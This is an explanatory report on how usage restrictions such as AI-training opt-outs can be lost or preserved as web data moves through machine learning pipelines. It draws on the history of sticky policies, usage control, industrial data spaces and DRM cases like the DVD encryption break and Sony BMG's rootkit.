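# Making usage restrictions travel with data through machine learning training pipelines

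## What does it mean for a usage restriction to travel with data?

A usage restriction is a condition on what someone may do with data after obtaining it. For example, a newspaper may let search engines index its articles but not let anyone train an AI model on them. A hospital may release scans for research on one disease and require every copy to be deleted after three years. In both cases the owner has already handed over the data, so controlling access to it no longer helps. The restriction travels with the data if anyone who holds a copy can still find out the condition, no matter how many times the data has been passed on.

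Machine learning makes it hard for a usage restriction to travel with data. Nearly every step in the training pipeline, from collecting data to releasing a model, changes the data's form, and the organisations that run the different steps have often never dealt with each other.

A publisher's wishes about AI training can be lost even when everyone acts in good faith. For example, a newspaper's server sends an article with the line "Content-Usage: train-ai=n", where "n" means no. This line is a preference signal, a machine-readable statement of how a publisher wants others to use its content. It comes from a draft internet standard, *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026). A second site copies the article, adds its own header and footer, and doesn't send the line. A crawler, a program that downloads web pages in bulk, fetches the original on 8 August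 and the copy on 19 August. An engineer building a dataset finds that the two are nearly identical and keeps one. The dataset goes public, and a company that has never heard of the newspaper trains a language model on it.

The publisher lets the crawler fetch the article because it wants readers to find it through a search engine, so it depends on the people who handle the article later to follow its preferences about use. Illyes and Thomson separate such preferences from rules about fetching a page. A publisher who wanted no crawlers could refuse the fetch, and then no restriction would need to travel with the data.

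### From web page to weights

The data starts as a web page, a document written in HTML, the web's markup language. The server sends the page with metadata, which is information about the page such as its date, file type or usage restriction. A restriction written in a form that machines can read is a policy. The publisher can put the policy in the server's response, in the page's HTML, or in robots.txt, a separate file that gives crawlers instructions for the whole site.

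The choice matters as soon as someone copies the article. The composer and campaigner Newton-Rex (2024), in *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*, distinguishes location-based opt-outs, which cover a web address, from unit-based ones, which sit in the metadata of the work itself. A location-based opt-out does not cover a copy at an address the publisher does not control. Nottingham and Krishnan (2026), in their *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL*, a meeting of engineers, publishers and AI companies, likewise note that when content moves to another site, someone has to transfer the robots.txt preferences explicitly. For photographs, IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* lists markers stored inside the image file, which stay with copies unless a website strips them to save space. Plain text has no standard slot for metadata, so someone who pastes the article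 into another site copies only the words.

The next stage is the crawl archive. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a foundation that publishes large copies of the web. Its August 2026 crawl ran from 7 to 20 August and holds 2.14 billion pages, as Paris, Nagel and colleagues report in *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). The foundation releases each crawl in parallel sets of files, which Common Crawl's *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024) describes. WARC files hold the page and the server's response lines, WET files hold only the extracted text, and the robots.txt files form a separate set. When Common Crawl began releasing that set, Nagel explained in *Data Sets Containing Robots.txt Files and Non-200 Responses* (2016) that such files are for crawlers and have no bearing on the analysis of natural language. That was sensible for linguists, but it means that a developer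 who downloads only the WET files gets the news article without the publisher's "no", even though the archive still holds it.

Tools that extract text from web pages discard headers and footers as clutter, which removes the terms that many sites state in the footer. Wikipedia's share-alike notice, for example, appears there. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a Dutch-first training corpus whose pipeline avoids this problem by searching the full HTML for licence links. With each document, the pipeline stores where on the page it found the links and whether the licences conflict.

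Then the engineer removes duplicates using a hash. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a short number, called its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, changing even one comma gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. Finding exact copies by comparing hashes takes little computation. In the pipeline of *CuraWeb* (2026), another web dataset, this step alone cut the number of documents from 184.9 billion to 41.4 billion.

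The two copies of the news article have different headers and footers, so exact hashing misses the match if any of that text survives extraction. Engineers catch such pairs with MinHash, which compares many small hashes of short word sequences. With the settings in the *FineWeb Datasheet*, which documents a widely used public dataset, two documents whose five-word sequences have a similarity of *s* are flagged as duplicates with probability 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴. This probability is 77% at a similarity of 0.75 and 98.8% at 0.85, so a copied article with a new footer would almost certainly be flagged.

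Which copy survives deduplication depends on a rule that nobody wrote with usage restrictions in mind. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents the pipeline behind an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers reduced 252.6 billion web documents to 9.7 billion, and from each cluster of near-duplicates they kept the most recently crawled one. That rule keeps the copy of 19 August and removes the original, which carries the "no". *CORTEX* (2026) describes a pipeline that would keep the original, because it retains the earliest occurrence of each identical body text.

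Each remaining document becomes a row in a dataset. A FineWeb row has fields for the text, an identifier, the address, the crawl date, the language, the number of tokens and the path of the WARC file that the text came from, but no field for a policy. A user could follow the path back to the WARC file and find "train-ai=n" there if the original survived, but not if the copy did, because the second site published no such restriction. Adding a policy field is not technically hard. *The German Commons* (2025), a collection of openly licensed German text, gives every document a field for the address of its licence.

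Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. FineWeb's sample row, a few lines about a peanut crème brûlée, is 69 tokens long. Training code commonly joins documents end to end and cuts the result into sequences of equal length, so a sequence may begin in the middle of the news article. A policy could only be stored separately from the sequences, in an index that records which document each part of a sequence came from. Records at this level are possible, since the Olmo 3 developers released a reconstruction of the data their training runs sampled.

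The last object is the model, which consists mostly of weights. Weights (or parameters) are the numbers that training adjusts, a little at a time, until the model predicts the next token well. Large models have hundreds of billions of them or more. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of 95 publications, that by default the weights do not link back to the training data. The part of the model that the news article shaped has no label, and nobody could readily identify it. A developer can still attach a policy to the model as a whole, in its licence or documentation.

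### Stating, preserving, enforcing, proving

People who say that a restriction "travels" with data may mean any of four tasks: stating it, preserving it through each copy and conversion, enforcing it, or proving afterwards that everyone followed it.

The industry has moved fastest on stating restrictions. In late October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced plans to support a training opt-out signal, according to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026). But even a clear statement may not reflect a choice the owner made. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) traced opt-outs on lists of Czech and Slovak websites and found that about three quarters came from the default setting of one dominant platform. Those site owners may well agree with the default, but the signal is weak evidence that they considered whether to opt out.

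In the running example, nobody preserved the publisher's statement. To prevent such losses, Zhao, Huang and colleagues propose in *On Durable Data Usage Policies across AI Model Supply Chain* (2025) that every dataset and model carry a policy, and that software derive the policy of each new one from its inputs and the step that produced it. Researchers call a policy that stays bound to its data a sticky policy. The proposal is a position paper and reports no test on a real training run. Keller and Thomson's draft *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (2026) already contains a rule that suits the two copies of the article. Under it, a recipient who finds several statements about the same item applies the most restrictive one and treats silence as "unknown". An engineer who pooled the statements of the two matched copies before deleting one would therefore keep the publisher's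 "no", whichever copy survived.

Even a perfectly preserved policy cannot enforce itself. Keller and Thomson write that preferences "are not a security mechanism" and that the recipient chooses whether to follow them. Publishers likewise depend on the four companies to honour their promise, as Abu-Fadel (2026) stresses in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*. Enforcement requires something more, such as a loading program that refuses rows marked "n", a gate in front of the dataset, or a court. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), a study of licences in AI supply chains, advises rights holders who need compliance to add contract terms or gated access rather than rely on labels alone.

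Finally, even if the company did drop the article before training, the publisher would have no way to verify it. Participants in the workshop that Nottingham and Krishnan describe said the main reason for distrust was that nobody could monitor compliance, yet they broadly agreed to leave both enforcement and audit out of the first round of standards work. That was probably necessary to get a standard at all, but it leaves the harder half of the problem to others. A European case shows how this gap can hurt a publisher. The Hungarian news publisher Like Company is suing Google over its Gemini chatbot. In his *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), the adviser to the EU's Court of Justice called the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the company's articles. The Court has not yet ruled. A developer who had kept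 every restriction would also struggle to prove it, since it would have to show that something is absent from a very large body of training data.

### Kinds of restriction, and what backs them

How far a restriction has to travel depends on what it asks for.

| Kind | Example | When someone has to act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training | A news article marked "train-ai=n" | Before training starts |
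| Purpose limit | Scans for research on one disease | At every new use of the data, and perhaps of the model |
| Non-commercial term | Photographs free for private and academic use | When anyone sells the data, a model or access to it |
| Attribution | An essay that others may reuse if they credit its author | Whenever someone republishes the work |
| Share-alike | A Wikipedia article, whose adaptations must carry the same licence | When someone releases an adaptation |
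| Deletion date | Customer records to erase after three years | On that date, in every copy |

A ban on training is the easiest of these to carry because it has to survive only until somebody assembles the training set. If that person obeys it, the article never enters the model and nothing further needs a label. The other kinds permit some use, so they can still apply after training. General-purpose models handle them badly because, as Nottingham and Krishnan note, a model cannot exclude part of its training data for a particular task. A developer who wants to respect "non-commercial only" must therefore either omit the data or build a separate model for each combination of conditions. Three independent yes-or-no conditions could require eight models. Under Keller and Thomson's draft, developers would pass on preferences with any model they distribute, but the working group has not decided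 whether to keep that passage.

The same words can also have very different legal force. A stated preference binds nobody, while a law binds everyone it covers, whether or not they agreed to it. A copyright licence lets others do what the law would otherwise forbid, on conditions such as crediting the author or sharing adaptations under the same terms. A contract binds only the parties that made it, which is a weakness when data is passed on repeatedly. In data protection law, consent comes from the person the data describes, who can usually withdraw it.

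"Train-ai=n" has no fixed place in this order. European copyright law lets anyone mine text that they can lawfully access unless the rightholder has reserved the right, and a machine-readable opt-out can serve as that reservation. Elsewhere the same line may be no more than a request. Open Future's *Divergent Mechanisms Elusive Vocabularies* (2026) notes that whether a stated preference has legal effect depends on the specific legal context. A private agreement can also override the signal. If the newspaper sells the AI company a licence to train, the company can train on the page despite the "n".

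Labels for whole datasets can also mislead developers. Hugging Face curated FineWeb and releases it under an open licence that requires attribution. That licence covers the collection as a database and does not give users the rights to each article inside. A developer who reads only the top-level label could easily mistake it for permission to use the articles. Developers can make a similar mistake with personal data. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of a large web-scraped dataset, warns that data is not legally "publicly available" just because a scraper can reach it.

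### Who wants restrictions to travel

Authors and publishers want control over copies they cannot see, and many want payment. Newton-Rex cites a poll of 4,274 songwriters, composers and publishers in Australia and New Zealand in which 95% said that AI companies must ask before using their work. He concludes that opt-outs give only an illusion of control and that developers should have to get permission first. Publishers have also made demands of intermediaries such as Common Crawl. *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*, from a trade body, calls on the foundation to ban AI use in its terms, which would turn a preference on a web page into a contract term for everyone who downloads the archive. Another trade body, Digital Content Next, has asked Common Crawl to stop collecting its members' protected content, as Tobitt (2026) reports in *US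 publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*.

Few patients expect a fee for a scan, but someone who agreed to cancer research did not agree to have the scan used in an insurer's pricing model, and may never learn that it was. Companies that pool data with suppliers or rivals worry that a trade secret will leak through a partner's own partners, though they at least have a contract and know whom to sue.

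Model developers have their own reasons to want policies they can read. A developer who builds on someone else's dataset or model takes on whatever restrictions its makers ignored, and usually cannot look them up. According to *Don't Trust the Label*, only 7.1% of the models on the sharing platform Hugging Face declare their training datasets in their metadata. Developers also want few and simple conditions, because following each one means giving up data or another model. Auditors for a regulator, court or customer need provenance, which is the record of where data came from, on what terms, and what people did to it. For the news article, an auditor would need to know that there were two copies, which one the engineer deleted, and what the publisher's server sent on 8 August.

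## How were policies bound to data before machine learning?

Sticky policies began in 2002, when Karjoth, Schunter and Waidner proposed that customers' privacy preferences move with their personal data so that every company that received the data could enforce them. This is easier to do between businesses that share customer records than in a training pipeline, because the companies know one another and a record usually keeps its form as it moves. Even so, researchers soon ran into most of the problems that publishers and model developers have now.

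### Locking data until the recipient accepts the policy

Anyone who holds a customer record can delete a policy stored next to it. Pearson and Casassa Mont note in *Sticky Policies* (2011) that Karjoth and colleagues suggested no strong way to prevent this. In *Towards Accountable Management of Privacy and Identity Information* (2003), Casassa Mont, Pearson and Bramhall had already proposed encrypting the data so that a recipient must deal with the policy before reading anything, a protection they called "strong but not impregnable".

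The 2011 article sets out a full protocol, using the example of a hospital that passes a patient's record to a research institution. The patient wants only research teams to see the record, wants it deleted after three years, and wants to be notified whenever someone passes it on. Besides the patient and the recipient, the protocol requires a trust authority, an independent body, such as a consumer organisation, that helps guard the key.

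The protocol combines two kinds of encryption. Symmetric encryption is fast and uses the same key to lock and unlock data. Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys, so anyone can lock data with the public key but only the owner of the private key can unlock it. The owner can also sign a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

1. The patient's software writes the policy, generates a new symmetric key K and encrypts the record with K.
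2. The software computes the policy's hash, joins it to K, and encrypts the two together with the trust authority's public key. It signs this package with the patient's private key. The recipient gets the readable policy, the signed package and the encrypted record.
3. The recipient sends the policy and the package to the trust authority.
4. The authority checks the policy and then the recipient. It may ask for a signed promise to follow the policy, consult a blacklist, or test what software the recipient is running. It logs every promise.
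5. If the checks succeed, the authority encrypts K and the policy's hash with the recipient's public key and sends them back. The recipient unlocks K, compares the hash with the policy it holds, and decrypts the record.

The hash ties the policy to the data. If the recipient changes "three years" to "thirty years" before step 3, the altered policy's hash does not match the one in the package, so the authority can detect the change and refuse. The recipient cannot replace the hash because it cannot open the package, and it cannot build a new package without knowing K.

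The patient's software can also encrypt parts of the record with different keys, so that a research team can read the test results but not the name. A recipient who passes the record on repeats the protocol and may add conditions to the policy. The authority has a lot of power because it learns K, so Pearson and Casassa Mont suggest splitting K among several authorities. If any three of five shares can rebuild K, two dishonest authorities learn nothing about K, and the system still works when two are offline.

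In another version, the policy is the encryption key. Identifier-based encryption lets a sender use any text as a public key, such as a name, a job title or a list of terms. The patient's software encrypts the record with the policy's text, and the authority computes the matching decryption key only after a recipient has passed the checks. A recipient who submits an altered policy gets a key that matches the altered text and cannot decrypt the record. Here too, people have to trust the authority, because it can compute the key for any policy at any time.

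Both versions restrict what a patient can ask for. To keep policies simple enough for software to enforce, Pearson and Casassa Mont have each service provider publish a list of the policies it supports, and users choose from that list. A company can therefore leave out any restriction it does not want to offer.

### Keeping track of who has the data

Companies were slow to adopt any of this. A few years after arguing that policies should be attached to identity data, an HP Labs researcher wrote in *Identity = Data + Policies* (2007) that little had changed in commercial identity management.

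Pearson and Casassa Mont tried to make the approach practical in EnCoRe (Ensuring Consent and Revocation), a British project with academic and industrial partners. EnCoRe added two tools to the encryption. A consent assistant, which could run as a browser plug-in, helped people state their choices when they handed over data. A registry recorded where each person's data was, which organisations had received it, and under which policies. If someone changed their mind, the system used the registry to send the new choice to every recipient. When a recipient did not run EnCoRe's software, the sender's system assessed how much it could trust that recipient and could remove details from the data before sending it.

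The registry is the part web publishers most lack. EnCoRe could list the recipients because every transfer went through software that recorded it. A newspaper whose article is in a public crawl archive has no list of the people who downloaded the archive, so it cannot notify them when its terms change.

By 2011 the EnCoRe team had built the core mechanisms but had not yet deployed them with a customer. The project's consent tools seem to have had more influence than its encryption. *Reflections on dynamic consent in biomedical research* (Teare, Prictor and Kaye, 2020) traces the idea of "dynamic consent" to EnCoRe. Under dynamic consent, people who give samples or data to medical research can review and change their permissions through an online portal. Projects in Italy, Britain and the United States have tried it, and one Oxford pilot passed participants' choices to the trial's management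 software.

Uptake was still slow. In a 2014 survey, only 8% of biobanks, which store biological samples for research, used electronic consent of any kind, although 75% were interested. Most participants in RUDY, a British study of rare diseases, never changed their original choices, so the portals have had few changes to pass on. Teare and colleagues suggest that participants were either satisfied or not motivated enough to look.

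### The binding breaks when the recipient decrypts the data

Pearson and Casassa Mont acknowledge the main weakness of their protocol: even with encryption, "after the personal data have been decrypted, the binding is broken". The recipient can then copy the readable file, keep it indefinitely or sell it. The authority's log records the recipient's promise not to do so, which may help in court, but it doesn't record what the recipient did with the data.

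Pearson and Casassa Mont considered several possible ways to hold recipients to a policy. One was a modified operating system that keeps protecting data after release, which Zuo and O'Keefe had proposed in 2007. Pearson and Casassa Mont thought the available options either scaled poorly or made unrealistic assumptions about the recipient's hardware and operating system. They also considered trusted computing, in which special hardware certifies the software on a machine. Watermarks and obfuscation can help protect content, but they neither enforce a policy nor protect the data after access.

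This weakness matters even more for machine learning than for patient records. A clerk may need to decrypt one record for a minute, but filtering, deduplication, tokenisation and manual quality checks of samples all normally require readable text. A developer who received an encrypted news article would have to decrypt it near the start of the pipeline, before most of the steps where policies get lost. The protocol could control who gets the article and produce a signed promise from each recipient, but it could not carry the policy through training.

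### Checking the policy during use

The trust authority decides once, when it releases K. Ordinary access control checks a user against a list of rights before opening a file and usually doesn't check again. *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) describes usage control (UCON), which adds more kinds of checks and lets the system repeat them for as long as someone uses the data.

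ABC stands for the three kinds of check. Authorisations (A) compare the attributes of the user and the data with a rule, such as one requiring the user to have enough credit. Obligations (B) are actions the user must take, such as accepting terms. Conditions (C) concern the surroundings, such as the time of day or the location of the device. The system can make any of these checks before or during use. Using the data can also change the attributes, for example by reducing the user's credit.

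Park and Sandhu give the example of Alice, a member of a digital music library who pays $1 for each hour of music. For a fuller policy that draws on some of their other examples, suppose Alice must pay in advance, agree to share her listening log, and stay in one country. She has $2 of credit.

- **Before the music starts**, the system checks that she has agreed to share the log (an obligation), that her credit is above zero (an authorisation) and that her device is in the right country (a condition). All three hold, so the music plays.
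- **While it plays**, the system takes a sixtieth of a dollar from her credit every minute and repeats the last two checks. After 90 minutes she has 50 cents left. If she crosses the border, the music stops.
- **After two hours** her credit reaches zero, the authorisation fails, and the system ends the session.

If the library sent a bill afterwards instead, the system would only have to check her membership at the start and add up her hours at the end. Park and Sandhu sort policies by the kind of check, whether it happens before or during use, and when attributes change. They count 16 combinations likely to be useful: seven for authorisations, seven for obligations and two for conditions, which never change an attribute.

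UCON's core model cannot express a duty to delete a scan three years later, because its obligations cover only what the user does before or during use. The model also describes which decisions to make, but not how to make them on someone else's computer. Park and Sandhu say that this needs trusted software on the user's side, but they leave out the details.

A training run can last for weeks, so a check that continues during use would suit it well. If a hospital withdrew permission halfway through, the system could stop feeding its scans to the model, but this would not undo the changes that earlier scans had made to the weights.

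### What a data owner can control, and what it can only observe

In *Distributed Usage Control*, Pretschner, Hilty and Basin (2006) address obligations that apply after the data has been handed over. They call an obligation controllable if the provider can ensure that the recipient meets it, and observable if the provider can at least detect a breach. Both depend on the available technology. For example, a limit of three copies may be controllable on a locked-down media player but not on an ordinary computer.

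Many obligations are neither controllable nor observable. The paper gives a four-step method for handling them, which a hospital could apply to its scans.

1. **Find the obligations it can control.** The hospital can require encrypted storage if the laboratory uses a system that the hospital trusts to encrypt every file.
2. **Find those it can observe among the rest.** It cannot stop the laboratory from leaking scans, but it can put a different watermark in each recipient's copy and so trace a leaked one.
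3. **Weaken the others until it can observe them.** The hospital cannot see whether every copy is gone after three years. It can ask for evidence that the laboratory's computers ran the delete commands.
4. **Attach a consequence to each observable obligation.** If the evidence does not arrive, the hospital might lower the laboratory's trust rating or take it to court.

Pretschner and colleagues compare this to traffic cameras. The police cannot stop a driver from running a red light, but they can photograph the car and fine the driver.

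To protect honest recipients, the weaker obligation in the third step must be one that anyone who satisfies the original also satisfies. For example, a laboratory that deleted everything will have run the delete commands, so it passes. But a laboratory can also pass by running the commands on one copy and keeping another. The method therefore avoids false accusations but misses some violations.

The same reasoning applies to the newspaper's "train-ai=n". The publisher cannot see inside a company's training runs, but it can query the finished model, so it might replace "do not train on this article" with "do not release a model that can recite this article". If a model recites a long and distinctive article, it was very probably trained on some copy of it. But this substitute would miss many breaches, because a model may be unable to recite an article it was trained on.

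Some obligations cannot be handled even this way. A hospital may have no way to tell whether a researcher looked at a scan to study the permitted disease or another one. In such cases, Pretschner and colleagues say, the best a provider can do is get a commitment and perhaps send reminders. They expected the first uses to be in controlled settings such as banks, supermarket chains and public administrations, partly because most violations there would be accidental.

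### Following every copy

Early usage control systems attached rules to particular files. A rule might forbid anyone to play song1.mp3 after thirty days, but a user could copy the file to song2.mp3 and play that. *Representation-Independent Data Usage Control* (Pretschner, Lovat and Büchler, 2012) fixes this by distinguishing the data from its containers. The song is the data, and each file, memory region or network packet that holds it is a container.

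The system keeps a table of which data is in which container and updates it after every event. At first the table lists the song only under song1.mp3. When the user copies that file to song2.mp3, the system adds the song to the entry for song2.mp3. A policy about the song now covers both files. The policy language can state that some data must not enter a certain container, such as a network connection, or that nobody may combine two pieces of data. It can also define data as deleted when no container holds it.

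That definition requires much more than running a delete command. It is also hard to apply because the same data takes many forms in different parts of a computer. A picture on a social network arrives as network packets, becomes an object in the browser, appears as pixels in a window and stays on the disk as a cache file. To stop people from copying it, the system has to block saving the cache file in one part of the computer and taking screenshots in another. The team built prototypes for an operating system, a browser and a window system, and connected them for the social network example. They did not analyse the prototypes' security or claim that nobody could get around them.

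The news article passes through similar containers: a web page, a WARC file, extracted text, a dataset row and a sequence of tokens. A table like this one could in principle track it through all of them if every organisation along the way ran compatible software and shared its entries. Tracking it into the model's weights is harder, because the table records whether or not a container holds the data, and for a trained model there may be no clear answer. Researchers in information flow control, which tracks labels through a computation, have studied how to handle outputs that mix many inputs.

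Enforcement also caused practical problems. *Mechanisms for Usage Control* (2008), by Pretschner, Hilty and colleagues, sorted enforcement mechanisms by whether they block an action, delay it, change it or carry out an extra one. A music player might change an action, for example, by playing songs at lower quality if the user hasn't paid for them. Pretschner's group, now at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), later built versions for Windows, Android, Firefox and other systems. TUM's *Overview* of the work reports that blocking often crashed software. A program that asks the operating system to open a file may fail if it isn't written to handle a refusal. People also dislike being blocked and look for ways around it. The group therefore turned to detecting violations and holding people accountable for them.

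Developers of a new training pipeline could avoid some of those crashes by writing each program to handle refusals. Adding blocking to the many existing data preparation tools would be harder.

### A common language for policies

For a policy to work in several organisations, their software must be able to read it. The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) is a standard way to write one. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, made it an official recommendation in 2018. Under W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2*, a policy is a group of rules, and each rule is a permission, a prohibition or a duty. A rule names an action and the asset it concerns, and may add constraints. The hospital's terms could look like this in outline:

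| Rule | Who | Action | Asset | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | University laboratory | Use | Scans | Purpose is research on one disease |
| Prohibition | University laboratory | Distribute | Scans | None |
| Duty | University laboratory | Delete | Scans | Within three years |

Two programs can interpret this policy differently on whether "use" includes training a model, or whether the duty to delete covers a model trained on the scans. ODRL provides a structure for such terms, but someone still has to define what each action means in a particular system. *Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL* (2025) notes that each application has its own way of describing what software should check policies against. The paper works on a precise method for comparing a provider's policy with a recipient's request, so that software can detect a conflict before any data moves.

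A shared method for evaluating policies was still unfinished in early 2026. *Denotational Semantics for ODRL* (2026) cites the formal rules as a draft dated February of that year. *From Access Control to Usage Control with User-Managed Access* (2026) describes an ODRL-based system for personal data whose developers had to create their own rules for resolving conflicts between policies. It leaves attaching policy information directly to the data for future research. One difficulty it mentions is that owners may want to keep their general policies confidential, but anyone who receives the data can read a policy that travels with it.

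### International Data Spaces

The most developed industrial use of these ideas is in data spaces, which are networks where companies exchange data under agreed rules. Each company runs a connector, a gateway program that sends and receives data for it. The International Data Spaces Association publishes a design for such networks and bases its policies on ODRL. According to *Data usage control* (Turkmayali, 2023), the association chose ODRL because it is simple and easy to extend.

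*Usage Control in the International Data Spaces* (Steinbuss, Eitel et al., 2021) describes how the system would work for a carmaker and one of its suppliers. The two want to warn each other about fires, earthquakes and other risks to deliveries. To do so, the supplier has to name its own suppliers, and the carmaker could then buy from them directly. The supplier therefore lets the carmaker use the data for risk management but not for purchasing, and requires the carmaker to delete it after 14 days.

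Suppose the carmaker's purchasing software requests the list of names. A program in the carmaker's connector intercepts the request and passes it to a second program, which compares it with the policy. The second program can look up missing facts, such as a device's location, and trigger other actions, such as an email to the supplier. Here the request comes from the wrong system, so the second program denies it. In other cases it might release the data with some details removed.

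The check depends on which software requests the data, which only roughly indicates how people will use it. An employee can read the names in the risk management system and pass them to the purchasing department by phone. Steinbuss and colleagues include purpose limits in their 21 policy templates, but say that enforcing them requires licences and certifications that were still being worked out. Certifying programs would help less with model training, because a laboratory can use the same program to train both permitted and forbidden models.

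The supplier also has to trust the carmaker's computer. Steinbuss and colleagues stress that usage control does not create this trust and gives guarantees only on highly trusted platforms. Their design therefore includes connectors with extra security, and trusted execution environments are meant to serve the same purpose in the processor itself. Steinbuss and colleagues still regard the carmaker's administrator as a realistic attacker. The administrator works for the company that the policy restricts, and someone with physical access to a machine is almost impossible to stop. The paper leaves countermeasures for future work. The checks also slow the system down, and developers have to build them into each application.

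### What companies use in practice

Catena-X, a data space for the car industry, is an example of this design in use. Under its *CX-0152 Policy Constraints For Data Exchange*, a company that offers data publishes a dataset, a policy for access and a policy for usage. When another company accepts the offer, the usage policy becomes the terms of their contract. Catena-X's *Standardized Usage Policies* gives companies ready-made clauses in ODRL, each with a legal description, so their connectors can negotiate automatically.

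Once the companies have agreed, however, the software does little to enforce the usage terms. Eclipse Tractus-X's *Policies And Contract Definition*, from the open-source project that develops software for Catena-X, states that usage policies "aren't technically enforced" and rest on legal framework agreements. Turkmayali likewise says that some rules in data spaces need to be managed by the organisation rather than enforced by technology. Eclipse Tractus-X's *Policies in Catena-X* also warns that a provider's conditions work only if both sides understand their legal meaning the same way.

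In the design of Gaia-X, a European data infrastructure project, companies negotiate a contract policy in ODRL, and each participant derives a second policy from it for its own software to execute. Pretschner and colleagues drew a similar distinction in 2006 between the policy an owner wants and the policy a system can enforce. The derived policy can be weaker than the contract policy, so an auditor would need to see both.

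Access control has spread more easily than usage control. Steinbuss and colleagues report that by 2021 more than 20 organisations were running Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy checker, in production. It could determine who gets access, but did not support usage control or managing data throughout its lifecycle. Usage control that follows data onto a recipient's machine appears mostly in prototypes and pilots.

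## Why did digital rights management fail, and does the comparison hold?

Digital rights management (DRM) makes a buyer's device enforce the seller's conditions on a film, song, game or document. Film studios and record companies got it onto millions of devices. The studios had money, cooperative manufacturers and a law written for the purpose, yet copies of their films still spread. Their failure seems to leave little chance for a newspaper that states its restrictions in one line of a server response, although the newspaper is mostly worried about a much smaller number of companies rather than the millions of anonymous viewers the studios were trying to control.

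### How DRM works

In a typical system, the seller encrypts the work and supplies it with a licence, a policy that the player software can read. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two Microsoft colleagues, gives examples such as "play once" and "use computer program for one hour". The player checks the licence and decrypts the work only for the uses it allows. The system also has to stop the buyer from removing the encryption, copying the player to another machine, or separating the rules from the work. Sticky policies also aim to keep rules attached to the data they cover.

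Digital rights management has to give usable content to the same person it restricts. Ordinary encryption protects a message between two people from a third. With a DVD, the buyer is both the recipient and the possible attacker, as the novelist and campaigner Doctorow (2004) argued in *Microsoft Research DRM talk*. To make the disc usable, the seller must supply both the locked film and a player containing the key. The seller can hide the key inside the player, but the buyer has the player and can try to extract it.

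Doctorow said that DRM systems usually break within minutes or days. Biddle and colleagues thought existing systems typically lasted months to years, but added that few people had much reason to attack them, because the protected material was of little interest and also available unprotected. They cared more about how far a break spreads, and called a system weak if what one person learns by breaking one player works on every other player. Sellers try to limit the damage by updating players after a break.

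### What happened to four systems

The DVD's encryption dates from 1996. Player manufacturers paid for the keys and had to promise to keep them secret, according to Judge Newman's opinion in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Studios began selling DVDs in 1997. In 1998 the US Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which bans circumventing such locks and distributing tools for doing so. In September 1999 a Norwegian teenager and two people he had met online obtained the keys from a licensed player and wrote a program that decrypted DVDs. The teenager seems to have wanted to watch films on Linux, an operating system with no licensed player. By the end of the year hundreds of websites were posting the program.

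Eight studios sued one of the publishers, Eric Corley, and won an order that barred him from posting the program or knowingly linking to it. The trial judge rejected the argument that the encryption was too easy to break to count legally as a lock, and Newman's court upheld the order in 2001. By then the program was widely available. Yet DVDs had become a significant source of revenue for the studios, and DVD licences still controlled what manufacturers could build. Doctorow complained, for example, that a licensed American player would refuse a disc bought in France. The encryption was an effective way to control the market for players, even though it failed to stop people from copying films.

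The music industry tried watermarks, which are inaudible changes to a recording that carry information. The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium, wanted players to reject a watermarked song if someone had compressed it, as people usually did before sharing music online. In September 2000 it gave the public three weeks to attack its technologies. Craver, McGregor and colleagues report in *Reading Between the Lines* that they defeated all four watermarks according to SDMI's online checker, although people still disputed whether the altered songs sounded good enough. The team had less information than a real infringer would have.

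The team turned down a share of the prize money so that it could publish. One member, Edward Felten, then faced a threat of liability under the DMCA if he presented the results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*. SDMI never agreed on a technology. It suspended deliberations in May 2001 with "no consensus", the trade magazine TWICE reported. Members then dropped plans to meet that September, according to TWICE's *SDMI Indefinitely Postpones A Reevaluation Of Its Future*.

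Sony BMG sold protected CDs that had to play in ordinary CD players, which had no DRM, so it put the protection on customers' computers. Software on the disc started automatically on Windows computers and blocked other programs from copying the music. On 31 October 2005 the programmer Mark Russinovich revealed that one of the two systems Sony BMG used hid itself with a rootkit, the kind of software intruders use to conceal their presence. Halderman and Felten found in *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode* that both systems created security risks, secretly sent back information about what customers did, and came without an uninstaller. One of them left software on the computer even if the customer refused the licence agreement.

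Sony BMG recalled the discs with the rootkit, and its first uninstallers opened new security holes. In December 2006 the Arizona Attorney General (2006) announced that the company would pay $4.25 million to settle with 40 states. A month later Sony BMG settled with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without admitting wrongdoing. Under that settlement, described in the FTC's *CDs’ Embedded Content Protection Software Posed Security Risks*, customers could exchange their discs and claim up to $150 for damage to their computers.

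Halderman and Felten doubt that the software was meant to keep songs off file-sharing networks, where every commercially valuable song appeared by its release date anyway. They think the label wanted to slow copying between friends and control uses it might charge for. The software enforced the label's business plan, which only loosely matched copyright law. It let a customer burn three copies for friends, which the law could forbid, but blocked moving the songs to an iPod, which was legal.

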